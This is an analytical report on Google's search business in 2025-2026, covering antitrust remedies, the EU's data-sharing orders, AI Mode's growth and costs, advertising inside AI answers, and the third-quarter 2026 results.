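Courts and regulators have tried to reduce Google's advantages in distribution and data. In the United States, Judge Mehta ruled on remedies for Google's search monopoly on September 2, 2025. He refused to make Google sell Chrome and let it keep paying Apple and others for default placement. But he banned exclusive deals, including for the Gemini app, so a phone maker that takes Google's money can also install ChatGPT. Google must also give qualified competitors part of its index and some data on how users interact with results, and let them use its search results for a limited period. Mehta later limited default agreements to one year at a time.

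Competition from ChatGPT helped Google in court. Mehta wrote that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search firm had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. This made him wary of stronger measures, and his caution helped Google keep Chrome and continue paying Apple. Alphabet's shares rose about 9% the next day. The same competition had pushed them down 7% in May, when Cue testified.

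Both sides appealed. In July 2026, the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the part of the ruling that lets Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states that had joined the case made the same argument in October. They said that without a ban on paying for defaults, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that it won by having the better product. Its lawyers wrote that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

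The case was still open in early December 2026. The Justice Department and Google had jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They were also back before the trial court over how to carry out the existing order. Google complained there that the government was demanding more than Mehta had intended (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

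A ban on default payments would save Google more than $20 billion a year, and many people would still choose its search engine. But Apple would lose its main financial reason to keep Google as the default in Safari, and it could sell that position to OpenAI.

### Europe's order to share search data

The European Union has gone further on data. Since March 2024, the DMA has required Google to offer rival search engines anonymized data on what people search for, what results they see and what they click. Google's first offer included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, which removed 90% to 100% of unique queries. Only one company had signed up, and it had bought only a small sample, according to the Commission's published reasoning, as reported by PPC Land.

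The missing queries were the ones that would have helped a small search engine most. Such an engine gets plenty of searches for "weather" and can improve its results for them without help. But it may never have received a particular question about a rare plant disease, and it could use a record of the page Google's users clicked after asking that question to choose which page to add to its index and rank first.

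On July 16, 2026, the European Commission specified what Google must provide instead. The table combines PPC Land's account of the old offer with the new terms in the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

| | Google's earlier offer | The Commission's terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | Not eligible | Eligible if they search the web |
| Queries included | Only those typed identically by 30 or more users | Most, minus very long queries and those with rare terms such as full names |
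| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | As little as seven days |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years |
| Price | €1.6 million to €9.9 million for a full quarter, based on market value | The cost of sharing plus a limited return |

Google fought hardest over chatbots and privacy. It argued that a chatbot is a virtual assistant rather than a search engine, partly because people don't use one to find a particular website. The Commission answered that a chatbot such as ChatGPT combines a language model, which writes the text, with a search component, which finds the pages and works like any other search engine. That description seems right, and it brings ChatGPT, Google's largest new rival, within the scheme.

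Google told a Politico newsletter in April that its security team had linked queries in the proposed dataset to named users in less than two hours. The final rules place every user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Companies that receive the data must pass yearly audits and may not try to identify anyone. The Commission also recorded that Google had contacted more than 60 outside parties about the public consultation and had paid several of those who responded.

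OpenAI could gain from the order, but less than the table suggests. Recipients may use the data to improve their search technology, but they cannot train general-purpose AI models on it, use it for advertising or systematically copy Google's results. The Commission also lets Google charge very large recipients more, and ChatGPT may well be big enough to count as one. The order does not directly take users away from Google. The main benefit to OpenAI would be less dependence on Bing.

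A companion decision requires Google to open 11 Android features to competing AI services, so that a user could, for instance, call up ChatGPT by voice and have it book a taxi in another app. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. Google must begin sharing search data in January 2027, and the Android changes reach users from July 2027 (European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026)). In late 2026, rivals therefore had neither the search data nor the new Android access.

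Neither decision carries a fine, because the Commission was spelling out an existing duty rather than punishing a breach. Its €2.95 billion fine against Google in September 2025 concerned advertising technology and came under older competition law. Both decisions are still binding, though Google can challenge them in court. If Google fails to comply, the Commission can open a separate case under the DMA and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $40 billion based on 2025 revenue.

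## The growth of AI Mode and the cost of its answers

AI Mode had over 75 million daily users in October 2025 and had passed a billion monthly users by the redesign in May 2026. Its answers are expensive to serve because each takes far more computing than a page of links. According to *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Google's executives said in October 2026 that AI Mode still earned less than traditional search. AI Mode's growth therefore helps Google's business only if some of it comes from use that Google would otherwise have missed.

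### Daily users and monthly users

The jump from 75 million users to a billion doesn't mean that AI Mode grew thirteenfold, because the first figure counts people who used it on a typical day and the second counts everyone who used it at least once in a month. If each of the billion monthly users had opened AI Mode only once a month, it would have averaged about 33 million users a day, fewer than in October 2025. If the 75 million daily users had been different people every day, the monthly total would already have been over 2 billion in 2025. Actual use was somewhere between these extremes.

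Pichai (2025) told investors that US queries in AI Mode had doubled over the third quarter of 2025. In *Q4 earnings call*, he reported that by February 2026 daily queries per US user had doubled since launch. This rise in use per person is better evidence of growth than the user counts, because late joiners tend to use a service less than early enthusiasts and pull the average down.

The redesign will make AI Mode's user counts harder to interpret because it sends follow-up questions from an AI Overview straight into AI Mode. It did not produce the figure of one billion users, since Google announced that number the same day.

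### How people ask

AI Mode queries are about three times as long as ordinary ones. Someone who would once have typed "vacuum small apartment" might now ask for a "quiet vacuum for a small apartment with two cats". Pichai gave the same ratio in February and October 2026, so newer users apparently write queries as long as early users did. People may bring their complicated questions to AI Mode and still type short ones into the ordinary search box, so the ratio doesn't show that AI Mode taught them to write longer queries.

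People are also typing less. In February, nearly one in six AI Mode queries used voice or images. By October the share was one in five, as Kanchwala reported in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, but that count also included documents, which may explain part of the rise. Google was also handling more than 50 billion visual searches a month, roughly an eighth of its more than 5 trillion searches a year if that total includes them all.

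### The claim that AI Mode brings new queries

Pichai said in October 2025 that AI Mode was "already driving incremental total query growth for Search", meaning queries that people would not otherwise have made on Google. Pichai (2026) repeated the claim in July in *Q2 2026 earnings call* and said the effect was similar to that of AI Overviews. He did not say how large the increase was or how Google had measured it. Reid had published a figure for AI Overviews, an increase of more than 10% in an experiment.

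On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, credited AI Overviews and AI Mode with growth in overall queries, "including in commercial queries". He gave no figure for either overall or commercial queries, so outsiders have only Google's word that the features increase queries and cannot tell by how much.

Google also has not explained whether a follow-up question counts as a new query. Pichai said in February that a "significant portion" of AI Mode queries led to a follow-up. If follow-ups count, a person who asks one question and refines it twice has made three queries, perhaps to learn what one search and two web pages would have taught them before. Otherwise, someone who used to refine a search by typing a new one would now appear to search less.

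Google could measure the effect with an experiment like the one on AI Overviews. It would hide AI Mode from one randomly chosen group for several months, leave it available to another, and count every query from both groups, including those from people who had AI Mode but never opened it. Comparing AI Mode's users with everyone else would be misleading, because people who search a lot are probably more likely to try a new search feature.

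The table shows invented results for such a test.

| Average queries per person over three months | AI Mode hidden | AI Mode available |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searches | 300 | 279 |
| First questions in AI Mode | 0 | 20 |
| Follow-up questions in AI Mode | 0 | 10 |
| Total, counting follow-ups | 300 | 309 |
| Total, not counting follow-ups | 300 | 299 |

If follow-ups are counted, AI Mode raises the total number of queries by 3%, since 9 of its 30 queries are additional and the other 21 replace ordinary searches. If they aren't, AI Mode slightly lowers the total. Either result is possible even if AI Mode's own volume doubles in a quarter, as it did in the United States.

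A good test would therefore also record how many separate tasks people brought to Google and on how many days they came back. It would need to run long enough for the novelty to wear off, and Google would need to keep people in the first group from using AI Mode on another device. Some of them would take their questions to ChatGPT instead. The test should count that loss, since a question that would otherwise have gone to a rival is an incremental query for Google.

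### The fastest query growth in five years

In October 2026 Pichai said that queries had grown faster, year on year, than at any time in the previous five years, and he credited Google's AI investments (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Investors were more concerned that growth in search revenue had slowed to 12% (Huamani, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, 2026).

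This was stronger evidence than the record totals Google had cited earlier, which a service can reach even while its growth slows. The comparison was also demanding, because query growth had already sped up in the third quarter of 2025. Pichai still gave no rate, so Google might have set the record by only a small margin.

The soccer World Cup, which ran from June 11 to July 19, 2026, may have helped. Pichai said that Search usage reached an all-time high during the tournament. A year-on-year comparison removes the effect of events that happen every summer, but not of one held every four years. If people searched 5% more than usual on tournament days, for example, the 19 days in July would have added about one percentage point to the quarter's growth.

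But the second quarter included 20 days of the World Cup and should have received about the same lift. Query growth still rose to a five-year high in the third quarter, and the tournament doesn't easily explain that increase unless the later rounds drew many more searches than the early ones.

The redesign is a more likely cause, since the third quarter was the first full quarter with the new search box. The redesign also made follow-up questions much easier to ask. If Google counts them as queries, the record partly reflects people doing the same research in more steps. Pichai also said Google was merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional Search into one experience, which will make AI Mode's contribution harder to measure.

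### Why an AI answer costs more than a page of links

For an ordinary results page, Google looks up and ranks pages it has already indexed. It can also store the results of very common searches and reuse them.

AI Mode repeats the lookup several times and then has a language model write something new. For the question about the vacuum and the two cats, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The model reads the question, along with any earlier conversation, and writes several background searches, perhaps on noise levels, pet hair, compact models and prices.
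2. Google runs each of those searches through its index.
3. The model reads passages from the pages that the searches found.
4. The model writes the answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. After choosing one, the model adds it to the text and calculates the next.

By a common rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses, where parameters are the numbers it learns in training. Google does not publish the size of its Gemini models, so the figures here are for a hypothetical model that uses 20 billion parameters, reads 4,000 words from the web and writes 300. At about three words to every four tokens, it reads about 5,300 tokens and writes 400. Reading takes about 210 trillion operations and writing about 16 trillion.

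Those totals understate the cost of writing the answer. The chips can process the tokens of the web pages together, but they have to produce the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. A 400-token answer takes 400 rounds of calculation and occupies expensive hardware throughout. Many models also write out reasoning that the user never sees, at about the same cost per token as the visible answer. A follow-up question adds to the cost because the model has to take the whole conversation into account.

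Longer questions also make stored results less useful. Millions of people search for "weather", but very few will use the same words to ask for a quiet vacuum for a small apartment with two cats. Google has to generate nearly all the answers to these longer questions from scratch.

### What Google has disclosed about the cost

Google has said several times that its AI answers are getting cheaper, but it has not said what one costs. In February 2026 Pichai reported that the unit cost of serving Gemini, not specifically in Search, had fallen 78% during 2025. In April he said that "core AI responses" in Search had become more than 30% cheaper since Google upgraded AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3. In July he said that better engineering and hardware had brought the cost of an AI Mode response to its lowest level since launch, but he gave no percentage. The three statements cover different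 things and partly overlapping periods, so the reductions can't be combined into a total.

The best-known absolute figures are old. In February 2023 Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Morgan Stanley had put the cost of an ordinary Google search at about a fifth of a cent, so an AI answer would have cost about 2 cents. If the 78% reduction applied to that figure, an answer would now cost a little under half a cent. This is only a rough guess, because the models, the chips and the length of the answers have all changed since 2023.

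The half-cent cost of an answer is well below Google's average revenue of just under 4 cents a search. But about 80% of queries earn no search ad revenue, and answering one of them costs Google about as much as answering one that does, such as a question from someone ready to buy a car.

Google's total spending on AI answers can rise even as each answer gets cheaper. If the cost per answer falls by 30%, spending still rises once Google serves more than 43% more answers, and AI Mode has probably grown much faster than that. Google's newer TPU 8i, a chip for running AI models, should help. It offers 80% more performance per dollar than the previous generation, which would cut the cost of the same work by about 44%.

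Google is also short of chips. Pichai said in April that Google's cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies, would have earned more if it had been able to meet demand. Google could therefore have rented out some of the hardware it uses for AI Mode. The lost income is a cost of AI Mode, though it probably isn't included in the cost per response that Google tracks.

### Building use before it pays

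Google appears willing to accept these costs for a while. Fox said in December 2026 that the company was putting user adoption ahead of immediate revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Google Executive Says Search Query Growth Hit Five-Year High in Q3* (2026).

The case for using AI Mode to answer questions that show no ads rests mainly on habit. In the invented example of 1,000 queries, the 200 that show ads bring in an average of 15 cents each. Suppose those 1,000 queries are one person's searches for a year, and AI Mode answers 200 of the queries without ads at an extra half cent each. That costs Google another $1, which it recovers if AI Mode keeps just seven queries with ads from going to ChatGPT that year.

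That is easy to achieve with someone who might leave, but Google wastes the dollar on someone who would have stayed anyway. Either person might also start asking shopping questions in AI Mode, where they earn Google less than in ordinary search, and the habit would then cost Google much more than a dollar. Still, Google has some reason to think it is reaching the people whose habits matter most. Pichai said in 2025 that AI Overviews increased searching more among younger people, who have many years of searches ahead of them.

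AI Mode also gives Google more information about what people want. Google's ranking systems learn from clicks, and a person who reads an AI answer may not click on anything. A follow-up such as "cheaper than that" replaces some of the lost information, because it reveals what was wrong with the answer and roughly what the person will pay. Schindler said in April that Gemini's understanding of intent had helped Google place ads on longer searches that were "previously really difficult to monetize", and that he saw room to show ads on more than the historical 20% of queries. Raising that share to 22% would increase search revenue by a tenth if clicks and prices held up on the additional queries.

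People also ask AI Mode questions that they could hardly have put to a search engine before. Someone who finds a leaking valve under the sink may not know what it's called, but can photograph it and ask. Queries like this are the most likely to be incremental, because they often don't replace an ordinary search. Many will earn Google nothing. But once AI Mode has identified the valve, the person may well ask where to buy a new one, and advertisers will bid on that query.

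## Selling advertisements inside AI answers

On an ordinary results page, a shop can choose a keyword and bid to show an ad when someone searches for it. Long questions make this harder because few people word them the same way, and sometimes a product appears in the answer but not in the question. So Google uses AI to decide which ads suit an AI answer. Since 2025 it has also added new kinds of ads and a way to buy things without leaving Google.

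### How Google places ads in an answer

Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*, a help page for advertisers, gives the example of someone who asks why their pool is green and how to clean it. Few shops would bid on that question. But the AI Overview might suggest vacuuming the pool, and Google can then show an ad for a pool vacuum. An ad inside an AI Overview has to suit both the question and the answer, and still has to win an auction.

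Ads can appear above or below an AI Overview in all 200-plus markets that have the feature. Ads inside the summaries run only in English and in 12 countries, including the United States, Canada and India. Google keeps them out of sensitive subjects such as finance, healthcare and gambling. This probably costs it a fair amount, since financial services were one of the two largest contributors to search growth in the third quarter of 2025.

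An advertiser's keyword settings also affect where its ads can appear. Exact match limits an ad to searches that mean the same as the keyword, while broad match lets Google show it for related searches. Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, said exact match can put an ad above or below an AI Overview but not inside it, PPC News Feed reported. A shop that bids only on the exact phrase "pool vacuum" therefore cannot advertise inside the answer about the green pool.

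Advertisers can't choose to appear only inside AI Overviews, and they can't opt out of appearing there. Google doesn't report the results of those ads separately, so a shop can't tell whether a click from an AI Overview is more likely to lead to a sale than other clicks. Google's automated bidding may account for any difference, but the shop can't check.

Google said that ads in AI Mode could come from the same campaigns: Shopping campaigns, search campaigns with broad match, or Performance Max, an automated product that places ads across Google's services. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes a conversation about golf shoes. The answer ended with questions about sizes and spikes. Below these, under the label "Sponsored", a sentence in the same helpful tone introduced four shoes from "local retailers", each with a sale price. Clicking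 on one of the answer's sources opened a product panel with more sponsored stores.

### AI Max

AI Max is Google's main tool for reaching these placements. It uses the advertiser's keywords, existing ads and website to find searches worth bidding on. Practical Ecommerce explained that it also writes ad text and chooses which page of the advertiser's site the user lands on. Advertisers still pay for clicks.

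Google opened AI Max to advertisers as a test in May 2025 and ended the test in April 2026, when more than 30% of customers' search spending was going through AI Max or Performance Max. By July, half a million advertisers had adopted AI Max, according to PPC Land (2026). Some later adoption will have been involuntary, because Google planned to retire an older product, Dynamic Search Ads, in September and move its users to AI Max automatically.

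AI Max can raise Google's revenue by putting ads on searches that used to have none, as AdExchanger noted. Schindler credited AI Max with "billions of net new searches" that Google could hardly make money from before, but he didn't say how much Google earned from them.

AI Max can also add bidders to auctions that already have some. In the invented auction for shoes, shop A paid $1.50 a click to stay ahead of shop B. Suppose AI Max now adds shop C, which never chose that keyword, with a bid of $2.40 and a predicted click rate of 7%. Shop C's score is 0.168, so shop A still wins but now pays $1.68 a click. That is 12% more, although shop A has changed nothing and isn't selling any more shoes.

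### Conversational ads and chat agents

Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) introduced several ad formats on May 20, the day after the redesign. For a Conversational Discovery ad, Google's Gemini model writes content to fit the user's question. In Google's example, someone who wants their house to smell like a spa or a rainy forest might see an ad for a scent diffuser, with text highlighting the features relevant to that request. According to WordStream (2026), Gemini also matches the ad to the surrounding answer.

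A related format, Highlighted Answers, puts a paid entry in a list of recommendations, such as language apps for a trip. Both formats include what Google calls an "independent AI explainer", in which Gemini describes the product alongside the advertiser's own material.

Business Agent for Leads puts a chat agent inside an ad. A student comparing universities can click "Chat" in one university's ad and ask questions, which the agent answers from the university's website. The university hopes to get the student's contact details at the end. PPC Land (2026) reported that the format was in open beta for English-language accounts in the United States.

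Google did not give billing terms for these formats in the May announcement. It told advertisers to use AI Max and Performance Max to get the most from them, so it probably charges by the click. Advertisers used to buy visits to their websites, but a click on "Chat" may not lead to one. A student might ask ten questions and rule the university out without visiting its site. The university would presumably still have paid for the click, though that may be a fair price for ten answers.

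### Shopping inside Google

Direct Offers, a pilot since January 2026, lets brands such as Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal show discounts in AI Mode to people who are already looking at products. The brand pays for the discount. In May Google said Gemini would also be able to assemble deals, such as product bundles, to suit a particular search.

Google has also built tools for completing the purchase. The Universal Commerce Protocol is a technical standard that lets a retailer's systems take orders from an AI service. Ulta Beauty began using it in April to sell eligible products inside AI Mode and the Gemini app, and Target and Steve Madden were using it by July. Universal Cart, which Google announced in May, lets shoppers combine items from different retailers and pay for them in one checkout. Few smaller shops had adopted the protocol by then, and a scan of more than 3 million websites that month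 found only 26 public uses of it.

| Format | Who pays, and for what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ads above or below an AI Overview | Advertisers, for clicks | Live in more than 200 markets |
| Ordinary ads inside an AI Overview | Advertisers, for clicks | Live in English in 12 countries |
| AI Max | Advertisers, for clicks | Live; out of beta since April 2026 |
| Conversational Discovery ads | Advertisers, probably for clicks | Pilot |
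| Highlighted Answers | Advertisers, probably for clicks | In testing from May 2026 |
| Business Agent for Leads | Advertisers, probably for clicks | Open beta in the United States |
| Direct Offers | Advertisers, who also fund the discount | Pilot |
| Checkout in AI Mode | Shoppers, for the goods; no merchant fee announced in May | Live with some retailers |
| Universal Cart | Shoppers, for the goods; no merchant fee announced in May | Announced in May 2026 |

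Checkout could change what Google needs to charge for. In the earlier example, one click in fifty led to a sale and each click was worth up to $2 to the shop. If AI Mode narrows the choice enough that one click in five leads to a sale, the shop needs only a tenth as many clicks to make the same number of sales, and each click is worth up to $20. Google then earns the same amount only if bids rise tenfold, which might happen over time because competing shops have a reason to bid up to the new value. If every click led to a sale, paying for a click would be almost the same as paying a commission.

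On the October 2025 earnings call, an analyst asked about the Wall Street view that purchases through AI agents would earn Google less than search does. Schindler replied that it was early and that he saw agents as "additive". He did not say how Google would charge for them.

### Users first, advertising later

Fox explained the plan at a conference on December 7, 2026. He said Google first works on "the user side of that transition" and turns to making money later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why Google's search chief insists AI is the 'best thing'*). AI Overviews and AI Mode belonged to the first phase. Google was now entering the second, which would "take some time".

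Fox said Google could have put its standard search ads on AI answers, but it waited because AI brings people to Search at stages of shopping for which Google had never really had a search ad product. Someone might now ask how to make a house smell nice before they know that they want a diffuser, or ask Google to place the order once they have chosen one. Google had begun piloting "discovery ads" in the previous couple of weeks. These are probably the conversational ads that it announced in May.

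The phases overlapped. Google was already selling ads in AI Overviews and testing them in AI Mode in 2025. But the pace picked up in late October 2026, when Google told investors that AI Mode earned less than ordinary search and that it would scale up ads there. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google extended AI Mode ads to 10 more countries that same week. The new ads can't all have been a response to the October results, because people had seen the sponsored stores in AI Mode as early as March.

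### How far the comparison with mobile holds

Fox compared the plan to Google's move from desktop computers to phones, which is partly reassuring. Clicks on phones were cheaper at first because small screens and awkward checkouts made a sale less likely. In the third quarter of 2012, Google's cost per click was 15% lower than a year earlier, but paid clicks were up 33%, which together imply about 13% more revenue. Cost per click kept falling for several years while Google's advertising business grew. Growth in countries with cheaper ads also lowered the average cost per click.

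Google also sped up that move by combining desktop and mobile campaigns in 2013, so that ads ran on phones by default. AI Max has a similar role now, since advertisers who rely on exact keywords can't get their ads into AI answers.

But in 2012 the problem was that mobile clicks sold for less, and Google made up for it by selling more of them. People searching on a phone still saw a list of links and usually had to click on something to get an answer. In AI Mode, they may read the answer and stop. If AI answers increase queries by 10% but reduce paid clicks per query by 25%, Google gets 17.5% fewer paid clicks and needs a cost per click about 21% higher to earn the same revenue. Google would then depend on advertisers accepting higher prices to make up for lower volume, the reverse of what happened with mobile.

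Advertisers may accept the shift to AI answers if the remaining clicks come from people who are readier to buy. Google also has less time to adapt than it had when searches moved to phones, because no rival in 2012 was gaining users the way ChatGPT has. An AI answer also costs Google more than a page of links, whereas a phone search cost about as much to answer as a desktop search.

### What Google says about the results

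Google's best-known claim about these ads came on the October 2025 call, when Schindler said that even with the current level of ads above, below and within AI Overviews, "we see the monetization at approximately the same rate". If that is right, the summaries had not reduced what Google earned from the searches where they appeared.

Schindler didn't explain how Google measured this. An overall rate can stay the same while some searches earn less and others more. A search for running shoes might lose paid clicks to the summary while a question about sore knees gains an ad for insoles. Google's revenue would stay the same, but a shoe shop could get fewer customers. The claim also concerns revenue, not profit, so it leaves out the cost of generating the summaries.

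The parity claim also applied to the mix of searches in 2025. By July 2026 AI Overviews had spread to more commercial queries, where a lost click costs Google money. According to PPC Land's account of that quarter's call, Schindler described AI Overviews' earnings as encouraging, which is a weaker claim than parity. These statements did not cover AI Mode, and in October 2025 Schindler said it was too early to discuss the details of the ad tests there.

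Google's figures for AI Max have varied. In May 2025 it claimed 14% more conversions (sales or other results an advertiser wants). Digiday's *‘CPC pain is real’*, published about a year after the launch, gave Google's figure as 7%. In July 2026 Schindler said that advertisers using AI Max or Performance Max got an average of 15% more conversions, or more value, for a similar return on their spending. All of these numbers come from Google, as do its success stories, such as Hilton's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa getting a third more clicks for a fifth of the spending.

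Independent tests from November 2025 found that AI Max had a higher cost per conversion than exact, phrase or broad match in the same campaigns. Both results could be true. Suppose a shop pays $1,000 in advertising for 100 sales, and AI Max adds 15 more at $14 each. Sales rise 15%, and the average cost per sale rises only from $10 to about $10.52, which looks similar. But each additional sale costs 40% more than the original ones. Whether that is a good deal depends on the shop's profit margin and on whether some of those 15 customers would have bought anyway.

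Rijo (2026), in *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs*, criticized an August 17 change to Google's automated bidding that pulled campaigns back towards the return their owners had set as a target. An advertiser might have a target of $2 in sales for each dollar of ads but be getting $4. Moving closer to the target can bring in more sales, but each sale costs more in ads. An advertiser who set a low target out of caution could end up worse off.

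### Click prices in independent data

The marketing agency Tinuiti reported that its clients' spending on Google search ads rose 10% in the third quarter of 2025, with clicks up 11% and cost per click down 1% (Search Engine Land (2025)). In the fourth quarter, spending rose 13%, clicks grew at their fastest rate since early 2021, and cost per click fell slightly again, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search ad clicks hit five-year high as Q4 spend rises 13%*.

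This is weaker evidence than it looks that AI answers had not hurt ad clicks, because Amazon had stopped bidding for Google's shopping ads in the United States in 2025. Other retailers picked up the clicks Amazon would have bought, so Tinuiti's clients could get more clicks at lower prices even if the total number of ad clicks had not changed. Alphabet reported that paid clicks and cost per click both rose 7% worldwide in the third quarter of 2025.

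MediaPost's *Google Search Ad Buys Becoming More Expensive* (2026) reported that spending grew just under 14% in the third quarter of 2026, about as fast as before, but the growth apparently came from higher prices instead of additional clicks. Tinuiti's *Digital Ads Benchmark Report Q3 2026* (2026) also found roughly steady growth in Google search spending, with prices rising faster again on several advertising channels. Amazon had left about a year earlier, so its departure no longer made the yearly comparison look better, and AI may therefore not be the main reason for the change.

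Other accounts do link higher prices to AI. Optmyzr's *The State of Google Ads Q2 2026 Benchmark Report* (2026) concluded that AI Overviews were reducing the space for ads, so advertisers paid more per click, although their overall results were still better than a year earlier. The media buyers who spoke to Digiday mostly reported price increases of 10% to 15%, and up to 25% for some clients. Adthena, which sells search-advertising data, estimated that the number of advertisers in search auctions had grown 35% in a year. More bidders for fewer slots would raise prices, much as shop C did in the example.

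Optmyzr and Adthena both sell services to worried advertisers, and Digiday spoke to only a handful of buyers. Still, their accounts show the same trend as the later spending data. Higher prices help Google for now, but they are a less secure source of growth than more clicks because advertisers can spend elsewhere.

### What advertisers are doing with their budgets

Some advertisers are spending more on Google because its AI answers have reduced their free visits. David Dweck, the president of Go Fish Digital, told Digiday that his agency's clients had increased search spending by 15%. He said ordinary listings had become less valuable and companies were buying ads to "prop up" their results. If that is common, some of Google's advertising growth comes from companies paying to replace visits they used to get for free. Their higher spending doesn't mean they are happier with Google.

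Others have become more cautious. Rijo (2026), in *Google moves brand AI Overviews aside as buyers question search budgets*, summarized Digiday's interviews with 18 media buyers in November 2026. One said that 10% to 20% of the Google budget was "becoming less automatic". Another estimated the share at about 10%, possibly rising to 20% to 30% around Black Friday. These figures cover spending that clients wanted to examine, so they do not measure how much had left Google.

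*Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) describes a clearer case that The New York Times reported that month. Over a year, Marshall Evans, who places search ads for small businesses, had cut one client's spending from $2,000 to $500 a month. He was putting money into Reddit and the streaming service Tubi, and he complained that AI took up a large part of the results page.

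This example involves one client and $18,000 a year. Tinuiti manages more than $4 billion a year in advertising and saw no general retreat from Google search. But its clients include large brands that can afford to test AI Max and absorb higher prices. A small business with $2,000 a month has less room to do that, and its departure could barely change an agency's averages. Google's search revenue was still growing in late 2026, so new spending more than offset any that left.

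Advertisers also disagree about how much Google lets them see. In a survey of 350 advertisers by the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, 39% said they were getting less data on the searches behind their ads and 45% said they were getting more (Jarboe (2026), in *39% Of Advertisers Are Losing Search Query Data*). A large minority are therefore paying for more automated ads with less information about what they are buying, though the survey gives little support to the idea that Google is hiding everything.

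### Advice and promotion in the same answer

Ads on the old results page had their own slots, and users chose between them and the links. Some of the new ads are part of an AI answer, which reads like advice. In *Google's AI shift is causing a collective freak-out* (Newsday, 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson described ads designed to appear inside the answers, perhaps with a chat agent so that the user never reaches a website. She contrasted this with OpenAI's statement that it would not weave ads into ChatGPT's answers. She also found that advertisers and people at Google were unsure how users would respond.

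Carolina Milanesi, a technology analyst, was more worried about AI making the choice. She said in WNYC's *Ask AI or just Google it?* that someone who asks AI to find a pair of Jordans may not know whether it picked a store because the store had paid or because the AI "did their due diligence". With a page of links, she felt in control of which answer she took.

Google replies that it labels these ads "Sponsored" and adds the independent explainer to build trust. Reid also argued that ads improve when people use natural language, because Google can tell when someone has moved from researching to buying. An ad for a pool vacuum is probably more useful to someone with a green pool than an unrelated ad.

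The label answers part of the objection. It shows which entry in the list of language apps is an ad, but not whether Gemini would have recommended that app without payment. The explainer might help, but it is "independent" only in that Google's model writes it instead of the advertiser, and it appears inside an ad that Google is selling. The explainer should be judged by whether it points out when a product doesn't suit the user, and Google did not say in May whether it would.

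The golf-shoe ads show another weakness. They carried the label, but the heading described all four shoes as available from local retailers, though only two listings showed a location. A reader who knew the block was an ad could still have taken the heading as Google's own advice.

As evidence that people like the result, Google cites a survey it commissioned from Ipsos. The survey covered about 13,000 online shoppers who already used Google's AI features for shopping. According to the survey, 75% of people made faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode. That doesn't answer Milanesi, because a shopper can be confident about a choice without knowing that an ad influenced it. A better study would show people real AI Mode answers, ask them to mark the paid parts, and compare their choices with and without the ads.

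## The third-quarter 2026 results

On October 28, 2026, Alphabet published its results for July to September, the first full quarter with the new search box. Search and other revenue was $63.35 billion, up 12% from a year earlier. In the second quarter it had grown 17%, to $63.27 billion. Growth had slowed for two quarters in a row, as Southern noted in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (2026).

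Revenue was therefore almost flat from the previous quarter. The time of year doesn't explain this, because revenue rose more than 4% between the same two quarters of 2025, from about $54 billion to $56.57 billion.

Queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, and on the earnings call an analyst asked why revenue wasn't growing faster too. Schindler said the rapid rise of AI Mode was part of the reason because of its "lower monetization", meaning that a query in AI Mode earned Google less than an ordinary search (Ehsan, 2026, *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search*). He said he expected the difference to shrink over time.

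### The other causes of the slowdown

Schindler presented exchange rates rather than AI Mode as the main cause, calling them "the single largest driver of Search deceleration relative to Q2". Alphabet reports its revenue in dollars but earns much of it in other currencies. Suppose a French shop pays €1.00 a click every year. If the euro has risen from $1.10 to $1.17 over the past year, Google's revenue from that click is up 6% in dollars. If the exchange rate in the next quarter is the same as a year earlier, that growth disappears.

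He also said that retailers in Asia and the Pacific that advertise on Google were hurt when the European Union ended its "de minimis" exemption, which had spared small parcels from customs duty. Media and entertainment companies, he added, had spent more than usual around the World Cup in the second quarter and then spent less.

Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, added that the comparison with 2025 had become about 3 percentage points harder. Search revenue growth had started to speed up in the third quarter of 2025, so 2026 growth was measured against a higher base. Measuring growth over two years mostly removes this effect.

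| Quarter of 2026 | Growth from a year earlier | Growth in the same quarter of 2025 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19% | 10% | 31% |
| Second | 17% | 12% | 31% |
| Third | 12% | 14.5% | 28% |

Growth still slowed on this measure, but only by about half as much. If two-year growth had stayed at 31%, Search and other would have brought in about $64.7 billion. Analysts had expected $64.85 billion, so they had apparently allowed for the harder comparison but not for the rest of the slowdown.

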